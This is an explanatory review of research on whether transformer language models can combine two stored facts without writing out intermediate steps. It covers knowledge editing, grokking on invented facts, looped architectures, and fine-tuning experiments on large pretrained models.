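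He and colleagues raised accuracy on the two-hop questions to 39.8% by writing the second fact into six layers at once. But accuracy on the unedited first hop fell to 50.1%, from 74.9% with the single edit at layer 5. They found that the edited fact had become so dominant that the model often gave it as an answer regardless of the question. Because the edited fact is also the correct answer to these two-hop questions, some of the improvement probably came from the model repeating it rather than from composing the two facts.

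ROME attaches a new fact to the hidden state that the subject's name produces at one layer, while ordinary training may spread a fact over several layers and wordings. A model might therefore reuse facts it learned in ordinary training more readily than edited ones. Testing this requires controlling which facts a model sees in training and in what form.

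## Models trained on invented facts

Researchers train models on invented facts to find out how a model uses facts it learned in ordinary training, which editing a finished model doesn't show. If an experimenter invents the people, their spouses and their birthplaces, the training data is the model's only source of information about them. The experimenter also has a complete list of the single facts and combinations in that data, which nobody has for the text used to train Llama or Claude.

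With such a list, researchers can test the strong claim. A fact is practised if at least one two-hop training question uses it, and unpractised if it appears in the training data only in one-hop form. A model that memorises answers will fail on any two-hop question outside its training data, while a model that composes may also answer new combinations of practised facts. If it processes an inferred bridge entity the same way as a named one, it should also combine unpractised facts, because it can already answer each hop separately.

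### Training long past memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, set the pattern for most later experiments. They generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts, for 40,000 in all. Each entity and relation was a single token, so a two-hop question had three tokens, one each for the source entity, the first relation and the second relation. The training data contained all 40,000 facts, but 5% of them were never used in its two-hop questions. In the main run, the other 38,000 facts were used to make 273,600 two-hop training questions, or 7.2 per fact.

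After about 14,000 training steps, the 8-layer transformer answered over 99% of the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With further training on the same data, that accuracy kept rising and became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On combinations of unpractised facts, the model showed no progress even after 2 million steps.

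The ratio of two-hop questions to single facts mattered more than the amount of data. With 18 questions per practised fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it finished fitting the training data. Larger models needed fewer training steps but failed on the same questions.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to see how the trained model worked. By layer 5, the state at the first relation's position represents the bridge entity. The upper layers combine this state with the second relation to find the answer. For a long stretch of training, when the model had only memorised its training questions, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but the model hardly used it, since replacing the state rarely changed the answer. Replacing the state changed the answer much more often once the model could answer new combinations.

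They explain the change by how much each solution stores. Memorising requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Composing requires storing the 40,000 facts, plus a second copy in the upper layers of each fact used as a second hop, for a total of at most 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty made the change happen sooner.

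The same reasoning explains why the model fails on unpractised facts, which no two-hop training question used. Training rewards storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if some two-hop question requires it. An unpractised fact therefore stays in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies the bridge entity. Wang and colleagues still found the bridge entity at layer 5 on questions that used these facts. The lateness hypothesis rests on the same storage problem, and this model was small enough for researchers to watch the problem develop.

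Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the model had to compare two people's ages or other attributes. It could look up both facts at once in the lower layers, so it needed no second copy in higher layers, and it succeeded with unpractised facts. In the other, the last four layers shared their weights with the first four, so a fact stored once was available at both depths. This model learned to combine unpractised facts, though much more slowly than it learned new combinations of practised ones.

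### Which of the two facts needs practice

Both facts in those held-out questions were unpractised, so the results don't show which one caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of data but also tested questions with one practised and one unpractised fact. They compared a standard 8-layer model with a looped one whose top four layers shared weights with the bottom four. They also trained a looped model on natural-language questions built from Wikidata.

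| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The standard model can use an unpractised fact for the first hop but not for the second. To see why the first hop is easier, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 state for a bridge entity in a two-hop question with a state for the same entity from a one-hop prompt. The one-hop prompt reached the entity through a different fact, as if "Morrison" inferred from *Beloved* were replaced with "Morrison" inferred from *Sula*.

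Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the answer stayed correct, first with states from practised facts and then with states from unpractised ones. Each improvement came at about the same time as the matching rise in two-hop accuracy. The model had learned to represent an inferred entity the same way whichever fact led to it, so it could combine an unpractised first fact with a practised second one.

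For the second hop, they tested what the upper layers do on one-hop prompts. A single matrix could predict the last layer's state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly, as we would expect if layer 5 already contains the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The matrix fitted clearly worse on two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, using hidden states for the entity and relation as input instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing, although this training included no new two-hop questions.

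Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had learned to map answers to the output rather than to reason. Wang and colleagues would say that those layers lacked a copy of the facts. The extra training could have supplied either the skill or the missing facts, so it fits both explanations. But missing facts are the more likely problem, because the upper layers could already combine a bridge entity with a relation whenever the fact had been practised.

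They also tested something close to the strong claim by comparing the state for an inferred bridge entity at layer 5 with the state for the same entity at layer 1 when the prompt names it. The cosine similarity was −0.003 in the standard model, meaning the two states were nearly orthogonal, and 0.81 in the looped model. Using the same weights for both hops had led the looped model to represent inferred and named entities similarly.

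### Moving a fact to the second-hop position

A standard transformer can also learn to combine unpractised facts if the training data presents them differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the 8-layer design and added a second version of each individual fact, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position it would have as the second hop of a two-hop question. They added no two-hop questions about the unpractised facts.

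In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered every combination of unpractised facts correctly. Without the shifted versions, accuracy stayed near zero. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new training data:

- With shifted versions of only the unpractised facts, the model again failed to combine them.
- With shifted versions of all the practised facts but only some unpractised ones, it succeeded on only part of the questions.
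- With no two-hop questions at all, it failed even on combinations of practised facts.

So the failure isn't inherent in transformers that run each layer once. But the second result suggests the model still has to learn each fact in the new position, rather than reuse what it learned from the one-hop version.

It's also unclear why the method works. The shifted version still names the entity, so the lower layers could find the answer and leave the upper layers with nothing to learn. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format makes the model more likely to process both groups of facts the same way, but they don't test which layers hold the facts afterwards.

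### When looping is enough

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a 4-layer block on a dataset the same size as Wang and colleagues' main one and varied how many times the model ran the block. A model that ran it once never learned to combine unpractised facts. A model that ran it twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran it four times after about 2,000. A standard 8-layer model that used as much computation as the two-run model found the bridge entity in questions that combined unpractised facts, but not the answer.

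The looped models learned in three stages. They first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer questions that combined practised facts in new ways. They began to combine unpractised facts only after their accuracy on questions of that kind was nearly perfect. In a separate experiment, running more passes let models answer questions with more hops than any in their training data, though too many passes made their predictions worse.

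Looping doesn't always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped transformer fitted its training data perfectly but remained unreliable on new questions, especially those with unpractised facts. The logit lens revealed the bridge entity before the second pass, so the entity was present in time. But the state representing it did not closely resemble an input embedding, the vector a model starts from when it processes a token in its input. Making the state more like an embedding improved accuracy.

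The number of two-hop questions per practised fact may explain why looping succeeds in some studies and not in others. Wang and colleagues trained their weight-sharing model on 12.6 questions per fact, and Kohli and colleagues used about seven. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a setting with only two or four, in which a plain looped model answered at most 1.2% of questions about unpractised facts. With less practice, sharing layers may not be enough to make a model convert the bridge entity into a form the second pass can use.

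### Passing the bridge entity as a token

Zhang and Chen also point out that most of these experiments train a model only on the answer to each question, whereas in ordinary training a language model learns to predict every token in a sentence.

One experiment used two separate groups of 500 invented entities that shared 50 relations. The training data had all 10,000 single facts about both groups, written in the form "a's r is b", and 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first group only. On two-hop questions about the second group, a standard model, a plain looped model and the researchers' own version of DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2%.

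Their new design, Baton, is a looped transformer that passes the bridge entity to the second pass in the form of a token. After the first pass, the model has a probability q(v) for every token v that might come next. Baton averages the tokens' input embeddings E(v) with these probabilities as weights:

slot = Σ q(v) E(v)

If the model gives the bridge entity a probability of almost 1, the slot holds almost the same embedding the model would have received if the question had named the entity. The second pass can read the slot, but the model never outputs the name. This is close to writing the bridge entity down internally, and it resembles replacing an approximate vector with the nearest entity's vector before applying the next relation map.

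When training scored only the answer, two of Baton's three versions reached 98 to 100% on the unpractised facts and stayed close to that level. Zhang and Chen tested whether the token format mattered by filling the slot with the untranslated hidden state, rescaled to the usual size of an embedding. The model still identified the right bridge entity on at least 99.9% of the questions and answered over 90% of new combinations of practised facts, but its accuracy on unpractised facts fell to 3% or less. This suggests that a bridge entity's format can prevent the model from using it for the second hop, even when the entity is correct, readable and available early enough.

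Training on every token caused new problems. In a two-hop sentence such as "a's r1's r2 is c", one version of Baton identifies the bridge entity just after "r1's". Language-model training also teaches that position to predict the next word, r2. The two tasks conflict, and this version scored 0% on unpractised facts. When Zhang and Chen removed that training target, all four runs succeeded for a while, with peak scores of 81 to 98%.

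Another version, Baton-Q0, computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no next-word target of its own. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy on unpractised facts peaked at 78% on average but fell to 49% by the end. The six runs finished between 14% and 86%.

At the end of training, the model still answered every one-hop question about the second group correctly, and it usually still identified the right bridge entity. Writing the true bridge entity's embedding into the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the second hop, even though both passes used the same layers.

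Part of the decline seems to come from chance details of the training sentences. Several words can follow a description of a person, and in a finite set of sentences some appear more often than others by chance. Giving the model the full training frequencies instead of one sampled word at a time raised the final average from 49% to 73% but didn't prevent the decline. Giving it idealised probabilities, which leave out these chance differences, didn't prevent it either. The decline disappeared only when training used these idealised probabilities and also ignored every word of the two-hop sentences except the answer.

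Learning to predict the intermediate words of two-hop sentences therefore weakened the second hop for unpractised facts, and Zhang and Chen could not identify why. Ordinary language models also learn to predict such words, but the result may not apply to them, because Baton is a small model with one sentence template and natural text may give a model more ways to keep the ability to complete the second hop.

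They also failed to reproduce the success of DiscoLoop, which adds a decoded prediction back to the state at every position between passes. None of their 32 runs learned to combine unpractised facts. The second pass was copying an answer that the first pass had memorised. When they stopped adding the prediction at the answer position, two runs reached 97% and 100%. The original paper does not give all its training settings, so differences in those settings may explain the disagreement.

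### Biographies in ordinary sentences

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used English text instead of symbols. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They also gave each person one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question asks when someone's closest friend was born.

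They divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group. The pretraining text included some two-hop statements about the exposed people, but only ordinary biographies of the held-out people. Each person's friends and enemies were in the same group as that person, so no held-out person could be a bridge entity for an exposed one. After pretraining a small GPT-2, they trained it on questions about 75% of the exposed people. The table shows its accuracy on questions about the remaining exposed people and the held-out group, with different kinds of two-hop text in pretraining.

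| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed, two-hop | Held out, two-hop | Held out, one-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that do not name the friend | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Both kinds, also as structured data | 76% | 1% | 82% |

None of the nine kinds of added text raised the held-out group's score above 2%. The added text made the model unable to recall some single facts about these people, but in most of these conditions it could still recall far more than enough to score above 2% if it could combine them. A Llama-style model of similar size gave the same pattern.

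Sentences that name the friend put both facts side by side, but on their own they didn't help even with the exposed people. The model apparently needed text that referred to the friend by description and then gave a fact about them, as a two-hop question does.

The 76% may also overstate composition in the exposed group. Text that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend lets a model store a direct link from the person to the date. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their added text taught the model associations specific to each person, not a general way of combining facts.

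Each held-out question combines two facts the model hasn't practised, so the study can't show which one causes the failure. Its results agree with Wang and colleagues' but can't confirm Zhang and colleagues' finding that only the second fact matters.

### Adding invented facts to large models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models already pretrained on natural text: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The training data covered 693 invented chains of two facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the data included the two facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the two facts, each in 30 wordings.

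The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them for the 243 test chains when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that the two open models gave the correct city no more probability than a city taken at random from another test question.

The researchers next tested whether the model failed because it stored the two facts in the wrong order across its layers. If that were the only problem and the model stored each fact at a random depth, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50% instead of at chance. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. Accuracy without written reasoning steps stayed at chance.

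This is evidence that layer order isn't the whole explanation, but order could still matter. Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts. And layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from prompts that named Hay, so they may have learned to use that fact when the prompt names Hay but not when the model has to infer Hay, much as in Zhang and colleagues' standard model.

In another attempt, Balesni and colleagues trained the layer 10 state at the end of "Russ's spouse" to represent Hay by moving it towards vectors from the token tables. This worked for the training chains but not for new ones, so the experiment couldn't test what a model does with a correctly inferred bridge entity. Shi's similar training term did raise accuracy, but it used real entities and moved the state towards the model's own state for the named entity.

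### One invented fact and one natural fact

Llama 3 8B did much better when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets linking fictional people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. After training only on facts like this, the model had to answer questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language.

The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions that combined an invented first fact with a natural second fact, and close to zero when both facts were invented. If it answered correctly only when it knew the second fact, it succeeded on roughly 31% of the questions whose facts it knew (0.20 / 0.65).

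Shortcuts can't easily explain this, because nothing about the name "Virtanen" suggests Scala. The name might suggest Finland to a model asked about someone's country of birth, and Shalev and colleagues found that models make such guesses from invented names. The training also contained no two-hop questions, so its earlier training must have given Llama 3 8B some ability to combine facts.

It's less clear why a natural second fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns one representation of Hay as the answer to a question about Russ and another as the subject of a question about a birthplace. That would explain the failure with two invented facts, but it doesn't obviously explain why a natural second fact helps, because Scala is also the answer to one question and the subject of another.

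Natural text may mention Scala in both roles often enough for a model to connect the two forms. It may also have given the model practice with the second fact, in phrases such as "the language's creator". Either explanation would fit the results from small models, which can combine an unpractised first fact with a practised second one.

The opposite test, with a natural first fact and an invented second one, would help confirm this. Editing experiments are similar, and Shi's models showed the same asymmetry in them, using an edited first fact far more often than an edited second one.

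### Both facts in one document or prompt

When Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts needed for a two-hop question in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of these questions without writing out intermediate steps. Adding a sentence about Russ's and Hay's heights between the two facts made little difference. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance when the document also contained the facts about three other couples, and it fell to chance with ten.

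This may reflect a direct association rather than composition. As Balesni and colleagues note, a model can learn to associate Russ with Showing from a document that mentions both. If a document has four couples, a model that had only learned which cities appear near Russ could pick the right one a quarter of the time, well above chance across all the cities in the test. A better control would check whether the model chooses the right city more often than the others in the same document.

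They also tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, putting the facts in the prompt along with ten other chains as distractors. It again answered some questions correctly. Here the model can use attention to look up both facts in the text, so it doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu (2025), studies this easier-looking task in 64 models trained from scratch. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a web dataset. The test prompt gives the birth years of three invented people, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing at random among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

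Almost every model stayed within five points of that figure, although the prompt was only about 100 tokens long. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models could almost always find a birth year stated directly in the prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning to the training data early.

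These results show how slowly the skill can develop from this kind of data, but they don't show a lasting limit on language models, since Claude Opus 4.5 could chain lookups in tables in its prompt. They also don't show whether a model can reuse a stored relation, since both facts are in the prompt.

### What reuse means for a random relation

In all the studies of stored invented facts, the models had plenty of practice with the second relation. Balesni and colleagues' models, for example, were trained on 450 two-hop chains that ended in a birthplace, but failed to apply that relation to a bridge entity whose birthplace they had not practised.

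An affine map from people to birthplaces can work for new people if the model's hidden states for them already encode where they were born. When the facts are random, nothing about Hay predicts the birthplace Showing, so the model has to store that fact separately. The strong claim then depends on whether the model uses the same stored facts for the second hop as it does for a one-hop question.

In the standard small models, the upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it in the second hop, and training stores only the facts that two-hop questions use there. The model can apply "birthplace" to a bridge entity it reaches by a new path, but only if the upper layers already store that fact about the entity. Venuto and Venuto found a way to store more facts in the upper layers without more two-hop questions. Looped models can use a single copy of each fact because both hops run through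 the same weights, but Baton shows that this ability can decline even when the weights are shared and the model identifies the bridge entity correctly.

Llama 3 8B's success with Scala shows that a large standard model can apply a stored relation to a bridge entity that it has only just learned to reach. It doesn't show whether the model used the fact it had learned from one-hop text or a second copy. Telling these apart would require a natural fact that never appeared as a second hop in the training data, and nobody can find one without access to that data.

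### How far the results apply to large pretrained models

Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would not help, because more parameters cannot replace missing practice. Their models, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, all scored 1% on the held-out group. They also cite the compositionality gap in GPT-3, which didn't shrink with size. But the gap did shrink with size in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, so the GPT-3 evidence only weakly supports extending the result to today's largest models.

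Larger models may also acquire a second copy of a fact in other ways. Venhoff and colleagues found that several text models use both early and middle-to-late layers to recall single facts. If ordinary training already places some facts in the later layers, training on two-hop questions might be less necessary than it was in an 8-layer model trained on three-token questions.

The small models had the advantage of being trained on the same facts thousands of times, and on several two-hop questions for each practised fact, whereas a rare fact may appear in only a few of a large model's training documents. But their random facts had none of the regularities of natural ones, such as towns being in the same country as their regions. Those regularities might help a large model infer an answer it had never been trained to give.

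In fine-tuning, Balesni and colleagues gave each bridge entity only two single facts and at most one two-hop question, which may be too few to make composing worthwhile. They also used names such as "Hay" and "Showing" because each is a single token, but these are ordinary English words, so the model had to learn a second meaning for them. They found that differences in learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing didn't explain why natural second facts worked so much better. The cause may be a more basic difference between facts learned in fine-tuning and facts learned in pretraining.

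The asymmetry between the hops is the finding most likely to carry over to large models, because it appears both in small models trained from scratch and in larger models after edits. It is harder to tell whether the complete failure on unpractised facts also carries over, since we don't know which natural facts are unpractised.

A better test would add invented facts to the pretraining text of a large model. One group of facts would appear only as plain statements. The other group would also appear in phrases that describe the bridge entity without naming it. No document would contain both facts of a test question. If the model used both groups equally often as second hops, it would not need the practice that small models need. If it could use only the second group, large models would probably need a second copy as well.
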